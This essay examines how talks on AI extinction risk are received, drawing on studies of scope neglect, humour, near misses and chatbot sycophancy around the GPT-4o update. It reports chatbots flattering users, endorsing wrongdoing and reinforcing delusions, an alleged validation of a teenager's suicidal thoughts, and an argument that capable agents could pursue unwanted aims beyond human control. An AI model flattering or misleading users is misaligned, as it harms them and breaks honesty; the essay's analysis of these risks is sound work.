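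Money is also a poor way to measure concern about extinction. Someone who offers $80 to prevent a small disaster can't offer $80 million to prevent one that is a million times worse. To find out how bad people think extinction would be, researchers need a question whose answer doesn't depend on how much money people have.

### Is losing everyone much worse than losing most people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, applied scope neglect to extinction in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks. He thought that catastrophes on this scale exhaust people's capacity for feeling and also seem to switch them into a different way of thinking. Someone who would never consider hurting a child may then say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He based this on conversations and had no experiment to support it.

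Surveys suggest he was describing a minority, though not a tiny one. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good or bad. About 69% said bad, 25% said neither and 6.5% said good. A sample of 143 people in China gave similar answers.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out how much worse people consider extinction than other disasters. Participants considered three possible futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which difference in badness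 was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

Parfit believed that the step from nearly everyone dying to everyone dying was far greater than the step from no one dying to nearly everyone dying, because humanity can recover from near-extinction but not from extinction. He correctly predicted that most people would disagree. In a British sample of 1,251 people, only 23% of those who answered the basic version of the question chose the step from 80% to 100% dying as the greater one.

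Other participants answered versions of the question about zebras instead of people, or about a catastrophe that makes people sterile instead of killing them. Another version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and another said that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans and parts of it with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share of each group who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one.

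| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Long and very happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims. The loss of the species is easier to notice when the victims are zebras, or when people are made sterile instead of being killed. (The sterility scenario had a clear effect in Britain, but the effect in the United States fell just short of statistical significance.) People also give the loss more weight when they think about the long-term consequences or believe that the future will be good.

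With a world population of eight billion, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the step to extinction kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts deaths accurately should say that the first step is worse, as most participants did, so the 23% is not another example of the bird result. The step to extinction looks larger only to someone who also counts the people who would have lived later. In one estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that could be at least 10^16 lives, or more than a million for every person alive today.

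Ethicists disagree about whether those possible people should count. When Schubert and colleagues asked a separate group of Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Half of the British participants who read the reminder about long-term consequences still thought the first 80% of deaths was the greater loss. Some may still have neglected the future, but others may have considered it and cared more about the people who already exist.

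People who work on the problem see it very differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited people who named existential risk as their most important cause, and in the basic version 24 out of 28 of them thought the step to extinction was worse. Someone who explains AI risk in public probably belongs to this group. They may say "human extinction" and assume the words convey the loss of the whole future, while most of their audience hears a very large number of deaths.

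Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked about priorities. Nearly 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Yet another American sample ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. These people's median estimate of the chance of extinction within a hundred years was 5%, so they did not think the danger was negligible. But when the researchers asked the first sample how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median answer was 30%.

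### The picture that the opening supplies

None of these participants had heard about flattering chatbots first, so a speaker can't avoid scope neglect just by choosing a different opening. A graver opening could make listeners care more without making them more sensitive to scale. If he begins with a death in a hospital whose AI system has failed, they will probably feel more concern than they would about flattery, but they will still be picturing one patient when he says that eight billion people could die.

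The opening could matter for a different reason. It may supply the picture people use to judge how bad the risk is. If Kahneman and his colleagues are right, listeners who hear about AI risk think of a typical case and respond to that. That case is likely to be the flattered user unless the speaker describes another, as exemplification theory would also predict.

The size of a catastrophe may not make up for a weak picture of it. If people multiplied the badness of one case by the number of cases, even a mild harm to eight billion people would seem very bad, but Kahneman and Ilana Ritov found that people add instead. They told participants about species in a nature preserve, some more appealing than others, whose numbers had declined by different amounts. The animal's appeal and the size of the decline both added to how important people thought the problem was, and how much one added barely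 depended on the other.

In an invented example, a talk's picture of an annoyed chatbot user adds 1 point of concern and the fact that everyone could be affected adds 4, for a total of 5. A picture of a child trapped by a flood might add 8 points and a death toll of three hundred might add 1, for a total of 9. The flood then feels nearly twice as serious as human extinction. Replacing the annoyed user with a picture as strong as the trapped child would raise the total for extinction from 5 to 12.

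A mild opening may do no harm. People value a set by its prototype when the items are similar, such as birds of one species or polluted lakes. When the items are different, some evidence suggests that people judge the set by its most important member. In an informal repeat of the Los Angeles survey, using ratings of importance, the results generally fitted the idea that a group of four species is worth little more than the most valued of them. A listener who treats flattery and extinction as separate items on a list of AI dangers might likewise judge the list by extinction, and flattery would then hardly affect her reaction.

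Assimilation and contrast depend on whether people put two things in the same category, so the effect of opening with chatbot flattery may depend on whether listeners group it with catastrophe. Even if they do, a speaker who says clearly that people would die and describes them gives listeners something besides flattery to picture and respond to.

### What has reduced scope neglect in experiments

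The simplest remedy is to let people compare harms. Kahneman and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a rise in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among elderly people. The cancer's average rating was 3.24 among participants who judged it first and 4.26 among those who had already judged the reefs. Order mattered much less for the reefs, which averaged 3.78 when judged first and 3.62 when judged second. Participants who judged the cancer first seem to have compared it with other health problems and found it minor, while those who compared it with the reefs saw it as a threat to human life.

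Comparison can also make people more sensitive to numbers. When the same participants judge several cases of different sizes, they are more concerned about the larger ones, though usually only a little more and not in proportion to size. But comparison does not always favour the larger danger, as extinction's sixth place in the ranking by Coleman and colleagues shows. Comparing extinction with healthcare reminds people how many lives are at stake, but also how much they want medical care.

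*Unit Asking*, a 2013 paper by Hsee and his colleagues, introduced another technique, also called unit asking. Donors first say how much they would give to help one needy person, then how much they would give to help the whole group. In the paper's scenario, a kindergarten principal wanted to buy Christmas gifts for 20 children from poor families. People who have just named a sum for one child realize that 20 children should get more.

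The original effect was large, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.88. Simmons (2013) repeated the experiment twice in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* and found smaller effects of 0.24, which was not quite statistically significant, and 0.48. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020) ran a large replication, also titled *Unit Asking*, and found that the method increased donations to help children, animals and the environment.

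Unit asking gave donations a single boost in the four donation studies in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, but people still did not offer more for larger groups. It can also backfire. *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* describes three studies in which 3,442 people played policymakers. In the first two, the single person belonged to a different aid project from the group, and unit asking made participants less motivated to help. It worked in the third, where the person was a member of the group. The flattery-first opening looks more like the version that backfired, because the flattered user is not one of the people the catastrophe would kill.

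Coleman and colleagues tried a version of unit asking on extinction. They asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely a risk to everyone in a city of one million would have to be before reducing it became society's top priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for the world from 20% to 9.5%, so participants did recognize that extinction was worse. But those who had considered the city first were no more willing to put resources into preventing extinction instead of improving healthcare or education; the difference was tiny (*d* = 0.07) and could easily have been chance.

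The reminder about long-term consequences had a bigger effect in the study by Schubert and colleagues. The share of people who thought the step to extinction was worse rose by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Participants read a few sentences saying that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but that extinction would leave no future. That comes close to telling people which answer to give, and they gave it almost immediately. Nobody checked whether they still agreed a week later, or whether the reminder affected what they wanted governments to do. Describing a wonderful future had an even larger effect, but a speaker can't promise that such a future will happen.

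Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10 to 15 minute lesson in multiplying the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences. Most of them answered the practice questions correctly, but afterwards they gave extinction no more priority than an untrained group did. The lesson did lower the median estimate of the likelihood of extinction this century, from 12% to 5%.

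## Does an amusing, quickly corrected fault make the larger danger seem trivial?

Participants in those surveys answered questions about extinction without first hearing a joke. A speaker who opens with chatbot flattery usually gets a laugh, and an honest speaker then has to add that OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days. Both the laugh and the quick fix could make the larger danger seem trivial. Researchers have studied the effect of jokes mainly in public service advertising, and the effect of lucky escapes in work on near misses. There is also growing evidence that chatbot flattery was never as mild as the jokes suggest. Speakers can open more seriously with that evidence, though this has its own risks.

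### Why laughing might mean feeling safe

According to one theory of humour, people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. The psychologist A. Peter McGraw and his collaborators call this a benign violation. Schiro (2016), in *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, illustrates it with a popular video of cats knocking over toddlers, which would stop being funny if the toddlers were getting hurt.

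The story about ChatGPT praising a plan to sell excrement on a stick works in the same way. The advice is wrong because an adviser should stop people from wasting their savings, but listeners assume that nobody put money into the idea. Those who laugh have decided, at least for the moment, that the fault did no harm. Most of them would stop laughing if the speaker added that a man had remortgaged his house to fund the plan.

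Older theories also connect humour with safety. Mary Rothbart proposed in 1973 that people laugh when something arouses them and they then judge it safe or inconsequential. Some evolutionary psychologists think laughter developed to signal a false alarm, as when a snake turns out to be a stick.

A joke could make a problem seem trivial just by being present, because people expect jokes in situations that aren't serious. It could also do so by being funny, because someone who notices herself laughing may infer that she can't be taking the subject seriously. If presence is enough, a speaker's joke can trivialize the problem even when nobody laughs.

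Both explanations concern the subject of the joke. Laughing at a flattering chatbot may persuade a listener that flattery is harmless, but it gives her a reason to worry less about extinction only if she sees the two as one subject. The shared cause that makes assimilation more likely could therefore also make the joke more likely to trivialize extinction.

### Funny advertisements about serious problems

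The most direct evidence comes from *Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015), which compared humorous and non-humorous public service advertisements on the same topics, such as drunk driving, seat belts and pet adoption. People who watched the humorous version judged the issue less important to solve.

Their second study, conducted with a non-profit that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health, looked at behaviour. Humorous advertisements prompted fewer people to look for health information than a serious version did. The advertisements were probably the films that McGraw and Warner describe in a blog post. In the original, a spokesman loses his temper while reciting grim statistics about birth control. Two new versions used gentler teasing, aimed at a member of the film crew or at the audience, and another had no jokes.

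Different versions of one advertisement make a reasonably fair comparison, but the pairs in the first study were much less alike. The funny film about drunk driving compares it to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear. In the serious one, a mother and child cry as the police tell them that the father is dead. The serious film might well make drunk driving seem more important, but the reason could be the father's death rather than the absence of a joke. This weakness is common. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, a 2026 review of 47 articles, Miczo and Zhao conclude that most experiments compare a funny piece of content with an unfunny one and don't vary the humour itself.

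For her dissertation, Julie Schiro ran four further studies with 985 people in total. In the largest, she showed the same twenty films to 491 people and this time found no overall difference between the humorous and serious versions. Another study used printed advertisements about texting while driving, designed to look like tombstones.

Schiro then pooled the results. The figures below are on a scale like a correlation's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

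| What Schiro examined | Relation to seeing the problem as serious | Relation to intending to act |
|---|---|---|
| How much people liked the advertisement | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Presence of humour, with liking or funniness held constant | −0.07 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| How funny people found it, with liking held constant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Humorous compared with other advertisements, overall | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

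Humour slightly trivialized the problems, but people also liked the funnier advertisements more, and those who liked an advertisement took its message more seriously. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Schiro concluded that humour is no more persuasive than other approaches, but could still be worthwhile because funny advertisements reach more people through sharing.

The reassuring part of this result is less well supported than the rest. People may like advertisements about road deaths because they already care about the problem, in which case liking the advertisements didn't cause their concern. In the study Schiro designed to vary liking directly, liking did not predict persuasion.

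Her smallest study tried to hold liking constant. She showed 81 students either the humorous films or heartwarming ones that an earlier group had liked about equally. On a seven-point scale, students who saw the humorous films rated the problems at an average of 5.03, compared with 5.55 for the heartwarming films. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the students didn't find the humorous films significantly funnier. The attempt at humour may therefore have been enough to trivialize the problem, so a speaker's joke may do the same even if it falls flat. Students also liked the least funny of the humorous films less than the heartwarming ones, so a failed joke may also lose a speaker some goodwill.

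### Discounting a joke, and remembering it later

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne (2007) studied how people process funny messages about serious subjects. In their first study, 212 students read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the material funnier tended to like him more, read more closely and argue back less. They were also more likely to discount the message as a joke that wasn't meant to change anyone's mind.

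Those findings were correlations, so the researchers then ran an experiment. They gave 204 students a message based on Chris Rock's comedy, in a funnier or less funny form, and told only some of them that it came from a comedian. The students processed both forms about equally deeply but discounted the funnier one more. The funnier form was no more persuasive at first, but it had become more so a week later, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember what a message claimed but forget their reason for dismissing it.

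A speaker whose audience laughs and goes home unmoved probably can't depend on a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion and found no support for such an effect.

They did find that humour helps persuasion a little on average, with a correlation of 0.13, equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.26. That is less than a quarter of the smallest anchoring effect in the large replication. Humour had more influence on what people knew afterwards (0.23) than on their attitudes (0.12) or intentions (0.09). A flattery-first opening might therefore be better at helping listeners remember how training can go wrong than at getting them to act on it.

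In the same analysis, humour related to the message worked better on people highly involved in the subject, and a moderate amount of humour was more persuasive than very little or a great deal. A brief story about chatbot flattery is at least related to AI risk, and it would be easier to defend than a long series of ridiculous screenshots.

These averages cover many kinds of messages. AI catastrophe is a severe subject, and reviewers are more cautious about using humour for those. *Health Message Outcomes of Humor Appeals*, a review of 62 experiments, found that humour can influence attitudes and behaviour but cautioned against using it for severe or high-risk conditions. Yet some researchers whom Schiro cites see a use for humour when a subject is frightening, because it can make a threat feel safe enough to think about. On that view, a joke could keep listeners from shutting out a talk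 about extinction, provided the talk also contains something to fear.

The screenshots that spread during the GPT-4o episode were complaints, so research on humorous complaints is relevant. *Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015) reports six studies using social media posts and online reviews. Humor helped people who wanted to warn others, entertain them or make a good impression. But according to Schiro's summary of this research, humorous complaints got less sympathy and less redress than serious ones, because the joke made the problem seem benign. Someone who posts that ChatGPT called his terrible idea genius may therefore reach a large audience but convince few people that anything needs fixing.

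### Humour and fear about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison than seat belts, since the danger is global, much of it lies in the future, and people disagree about how serious it is. Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening video about climate change, a humorous one, an informational one or an unrelated control video. The frightening and humorous videos both increased viewers' intention to take part in activism, and the frightening one also increased their sense of risk.

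On these results, a speaker might use humour to get people involved and fear to tell them how bad things could get. But when Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, they failed to reproduce the main effects of either fear or humour. Their preregistered study, *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, used the same videos and measures and a similar sample. The effect of humour on perceived risk again depended on age, with humour persuading only the youngest participants, those aged 18 to 21. FORRT records the replication as mixed.

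Comedy can also express anger. *Kimmel on Climate* describes an experiment that edited a climate segment from Jimmy Kimmel's late-night television show to contain humour, indignation, both or neither. It found that a late-night host can affect young adults' perception of climate risk and their intentions, but only under certain conditions. A speaker on AI would do the equivalent by getting a laugh from the flattering chatbot and then showing anger at the decision to release it. The anger would make clear to listeners that laughing at the fault did not mean it was unimportant.

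The experiments give little reason to think that one opening joke will ruin a talk. The trivializing effect is small where it appears at all, and a likeable speaker may make up for it. But the studies tested funny messages about drunk driving or the climate, in which the joke and the danger shared a subject. None of them followed a joke about a small problem with a serious claim about a far larger one.

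### Escaping harm can make people less careful

The quick correction may reassure even listeners who don't find the fault funny. Research on near misses helps explain why a story that ends well can leave people feeling safer than they should.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because people count a near miss as a success. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who was short of time and launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. One group read that the mission went smoothly. A second read that the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still send back its data because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. A third read that the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

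The manager took the same risk every time, so participants should have rated him the same. They rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, but lower after the failure. OpenAI made a somewhat similar decision when it released its update despite some expert testers' doubts. Listeners who judge that decision by how the episode ended may conclude that it was reasonable.

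In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover. A severe storm was very likely, and participants knew that driving through one carried a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about rovers that had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

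Both groups knew the odds, so the near misses seem to have made the same probability feel safer. Similarly, a listener could accept a 5% chance of AI catastrophe and still feel relaxed about it, because every AI fault she has heard of ended with a correction and an apology. A survey that measured only her probability estimate would not show that she felt safer.

Near misses don't always reassure people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used hazards such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig, and found that whether a near miss leads to complacency or action depends on how people interpret it. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more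 risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to protect themselves.

A family whose house has survived three hurricanes may decide to stay for the fourth if they remember only that the house is still standing. They are more likely to leave if they remember that a tree fell across the driveway ten minutes after their daughter had been playing there. The second memory includes how easily the storm could have killed someone.

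### Was the flattering update a lucky escape?

A speaker can say that the safeguards worked in the GPT-4o episode, because the company listened to complaints and acted on them, or that OpenAI was lucky to find out so soon, since its own tests had missed the problem. The fault came to light quickly largely because it was ridiculous enough for people to post screenshots of it. If the update had flattered only lonely users, and only a little, it would have prompted far fewer jokes and might have stayed in use for months.

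This second description also makes better use of the comedy. The speaker can let the audience laugh at the business plan, then point out that its absurdity made the fault easy to notice. That gives listeners a reason to worry about faults that aren't funny. Nobody has tested this version on an audience, but it follows the near-miss research by drawing attention to how the story could have ended.

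Research by Tinsley and colleagues applies only partly to OpenAI's withdrawal of the update. They study good outcomes that depended on chance and expressly exclude last-minute rescues. The withdrawal was partly a rescue, because users and engineers responded to the fault, and a listener can fairly credit them for that.

A speaker who says "we were lucky" is describing a near miss, so he also has to name the disaster that nearly happened. People might have stopped taking their medication because ChatGPT praised the decision, or put their savings into a hopeless company. Those would have been serious harms to the people involved, but the episode could not have ended in human extinction. If the speaker implies that it nearly did, listeners who notice the exaggeration will have good reason to doubt the rest of his talk.

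The experiments also asked people about the same hazard again, such as another storm. The flattery-first opening moves from one hazard to a very different one, so the reassurance may not transfer. A listener could feel safe from flattering chatbots and still worry about a system that its developers can't switch off.

### A more serious kind of flattery

The comic examples may also give a false picture of what flattery does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and her colleagues compared 11 language models' replies to requests for advice with human replies. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. If people approved in 40 cases out of 100, for example, the models would approve in about 60. The models were more approving than people even when users described deceiving someone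 or breaking the law.

Some of the requests came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. The models still took the poster's side in about half of them.

Cheng and her colleagues then ran experiments with about 2,400 participants on how such answers affect people. Some participants read replies to an imagined dispute, while others talked to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. A single exchange with a flattering model made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

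A speaker can open with this study without making flattery seem funny. The harm is modest, and the researchers measured it immediately, mostly by asking people what they believed and intended. They didn't follow participants to find out whether anyone lost a friend. But the people affected were ordinary adults, not people in crisis, and most listeners have had a quarrel and wanted someone to take their side.

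The preference for the flattering model also makes it harder to dismiss flattery as a minor bug. Users usually want bugs fixed, but a company that makes its chatbot more honest may be removing something its customers enjoy.

### Allegations about a death

The gravest case that speakers connect with chatbot flattery is the lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. It also alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in ways that encouraged emotional dependence and rushed its safety testing.

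OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Adam had been at risk before he began using ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Neither the complaint nor OpenAI's reply is a finding about what caused his death.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged outside the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This acknowledgment concerns the product in general and does not establish what happened in Adam's case.

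A speaker who uses the case should therefore say that the family alleges these things, and check the status of the lawsuit before each talk. A verdict could change what the speaker can justifiably claim, but a settlement might not, because companies often settle without admitting fault.

Adam died on April 11, 2025, nearly two weeks before OpenAI began releasing the flattering update. Whatever part ChatGPT played, the update could not have contributed to his death, and withdrawing it could not have corrected whatever went wrong. A speaker who tells the two stories as one is making a factual mistake. An accurate account weakens the impression that the problem lasted four days, because the family's allegations concern the model that people were using before the update.

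### What is known about chatbots and delusions

Reports of chatbot-linked delusions usually describe someone who spends long hours talking to a chatbot and comes to believe that he has made a great discovery, or that the chatbot is conscious and has chosen him. Flattery is a plausible explanation, because a sycophantic chatbot may keep agreeing when a friend would eventually express doubt.

Clinicians have begun to publish such cases. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the idea and told her she wasn't crazy. But she had also been sleeping very little and taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. A single case like this can't establish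 that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a rough estimate that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

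These figures are easy to misuse because they count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons, and some of them may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To find out how many cases are caused by chatbots, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or follow users from before they fell ill.

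A speaker can safely say that chatbots have reinforced some people's delusions, and that this is what we would expect from a system trained to please. Saying that flattery is driving half a million people mad each week would misrepresent the evidence and give a sceptical listener an easy reason to dismiss whatever came next.

### What a graver example gains, and where it can lead

Replacing the comic story with one about a death solves some problems. Listeners won't laugh at it, so they won't take their amusement as a sign that the subject is harmless. It also gives them a stronger picture to respond to when the speaker describes a catastrophe, and the jump to a disaster that kills people is smaller.

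The audience may respond strongly to a different problem, though. Someone who hears about a teenager and a chatbot is likely to think first about protecting teenagers from chatbots. Politicians and companies have also focused on protecting young people. In September 2025 Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. The next month California enacted a law on companion chatbots that includes special protections for minors, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

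These are all sensible responses to the danger the Raine family describes, but none would do much to prevent a more capable system from escaping its developers' control. A listener could leave the talk convinced that AI is dangerous and support age checks and parental controls without realizing that the speaker's warning was about a different danger.

Cheng's study could lead listeners towards product regulation in the same way. If the problem is that chatbots give one-sided advice, the obvious remedies are warning labels, independent tests for flattery and better consumer protection. Exemplification theory predicts this narrowing, because the case people remember also affects what they count as a solution.

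A grave case may also make listeners trust the speaker less, in two ways that a joke about a silly business plan would not. If he spends thirty seconds on a boy's death and then moves on to his real subject, some listeners will feel that he has used a family's grief to introduce it. Others will know that OpenAI disputes the allegations and will want to argue about the lawsuit.

Researchers could detect the narrowing by giving listeners a talk that opens with the comic story, Cheng's findings or the Raine case, then asking them to write down the one thing they most want governments to do about AI. If the more serious openings mainly increased requests for child protection or consumer rules, they would have raised listeners' concern, but not about catastrophe.

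## What does a flattering chatbot show about the risk of catastrophe?

Asking for age checks is a sensible response to a story about a chatbot harming a teenager. Speakers who open with chatbot flattery usually want listeners to conclude something different, that developers can't reliably control what they build. The same example can support either conclusion, but its mildness matters much more in an argument about harm than in one about control.

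### Harm that grows, or control that fails

One way to argue from flattery to catastrophe is to say that chatbots already do some damage and AI is becoming more powerful, so it will do far more damage later. The size of the predicted harm depends on how bad the present harm is, so a mild example gives listeners a low starting point. A million annoying compliments add up to widespread annoyance, and even a graver harm, such as users becoming deluded, scales up to a public health disaster rather than human extinction.

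The other way is to treat the flattery as a control failure. Developers tried to make a model behave one way, it behaved another way, and they had trouble correcting it. If they can't control this system, they may not be able to control a far more capable one. A driver whose brakes fail at walking pace in a car park may only dent a bumper, but she shouldn't drive on a motorway until she knows why they failed.

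The size of the harm still matters a little. Companies work harder on serious faults than on trivial ones, so a trivial fault that persists may only show that nobody bothered to fix it. Flattery is better evidence than a neglected trivial fault, because the GPT-4o update publicly embarrassed OpenAI and the company said it was working on the problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw this distinction themselves in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page collects press reports of people who became deluded during long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the inference from small harms now to larger harms later, and note that chatbots have also done a lot of good, such as helping with diagnoses that had stumped doctors. Anyone who extrapolates the harms should presumably extrapolate the benefits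 too. They care about these cases because the chatbots seemed to know better, and because developers were trying hard to stop the behavior.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the point with an imaginary man called John. He agrees that it is bad to inflame a psychosis, and that telling a vulnerable person he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe could do so. Then he says exactly that to his vulnerable friends. Yudkowsky and Soares would strongly advise against giving John a lot of power, even if his friends would have become ill without him and even if he is helpful to most people he meets. The argument therefore works even though nobody knows how many of these delusions chatbots caused.

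The comparison with John is less helpful for understanding motives. If a man acts against his stated principles, we suspect that he doesn't really hold them. But a chatbot may have learned what to say about psychosis from books and articles, and learned to flatter from people's ratings, with little to connect the two. Its inconsistency would then not be evidence of a hidden motive. Even so, developers couldn't use a model's good answers about how to behave to predict what it will do.

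Soares made a similar argument to the Guardian in September 2025, citing the death of Adam Raine. *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports that Soares thought the case underlined fundamental problems with controlling AI, because the chatbot's creators had not wanted it to behave that way. Soares spoke as if chatbots had driven teenagers to suicide, which OpenAI disputes in Adam's case. His argument would hold without that claim, as long as ChatGPT had responded in ways its developers were trying to prevent. Soares was talking about control, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought he was warning about mental health.

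### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the argument from a control failure to catastrophe goes like this:

1. Training rewarded a chatbot for winning people's approval.
2. The chatbot learned something its developers did not want.
3. The developers struggled to remove it.
4. Similar training shapes more capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.
5. Such agents could act on unwanted aims on a large scale.
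6. People could not stop them.

The flattering chatbot is direct evidence only for the three claims about chatbots. A speaker who goes straight from those claims to catastrophe asks the audience to accept the rest of the argument without evidence.

### Did the developers get what they asked for?

The safest of the six claims is that training rewarded approval. OpenAI has admitted adding users' thumbs-up ratings to its training, and companies don't usually invent embarrassing explanations. But nobody outside OpenAI has checked how much those ratings contributed to the flattery.

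There is also good evidence that the chatbot learned something unwanted, since OpenAI's own rules prohibited sycophancy and the company withdrew the update. More than one model had the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares retell a New York Times story about Allan Brooks, whom one chatbot had led into a delusion. He escaped partly by asking a second chatbot, which quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. But when the journalists tested the second chatbot, they found that it could behave the same way.

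The obvious objection is that companies profit from flattery. A company that trains its chatbot to win customers' approval, and gets that approval, has got what it wanted. People in Myra Cheng's experiments preferred the flattering model, and when OpenAI launched GPT-5 it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. On this view, commercial incentives caused the episode, and the remedy is regulation or competition rather than a breakthrough in controlling AI.

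The objection is partly right, since OpenAI probably did want a chatbot that people enjoyed using. But it is hard to believe the company wanted one that praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, because subtler flattery would have been better for business. Commercial pressure can explain why OpenAI chose a risky reward, but the result still went well beyond what the company intended.

Flattery is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's more ambitious claim that "you don't get what you train for". They think training gives a model drives that are only loosely related to what developers reward. But the flattering chatbot seems to have learned roughly what its training rewarded, and the mistake was in the reward.

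Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that training adjusts every part of a model directly, which makes its behaviour fairly predictable, just as people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest tend to grow up condemning it. S.K., in a point-by-point reply on the online forum LessWrong, answered that upbringing is much less reliable when it comes to extramarital sex. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a stake, since they have a book to defend.

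Flattery can be a control failure even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about its cause. Developers who reward the wrong thing, and learn of it only after millions of people are using the product, have failed to control the outcome even if training produced exactly what they rewarded. But the cause does affect how hard the problem is to solve. Better ratings and tests should help a lot if the reward is at fault, but much less if models develop strange drives regardless of what developers reward.

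### Is flattery going away?

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their page in August 2025, the evidence that developers were struggling looked strong. Most of the delusion cases on the page came after OpenAI withdrew the April update. In July the writer Kaj Sotala found it easy to get chatbots to encourage delusional thinking, and ChatGPT was still fawning over users on August 19.

But OpenAI reported progress with GPT-5. In the company's own tests, which used prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. A model that does well on its developer's tests may do worse in a conversation that lasts for hours. Still, cutting sycophantic replies by more than half within months suggests that the developers had some idea how to fix the problem.

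The figures published in 2026 don't continue that series. Anthropic's 9% for personal guidance comes from real use of a different company's chatbot, so we can't use it to judge whether OpenAI's rate has gone up or down. Cheng's comparison of 11 models suggests that flattery was still widespread across the industry. The evidence suggests that flattery has become less common in at least some products, but that nobody has eliminated it.

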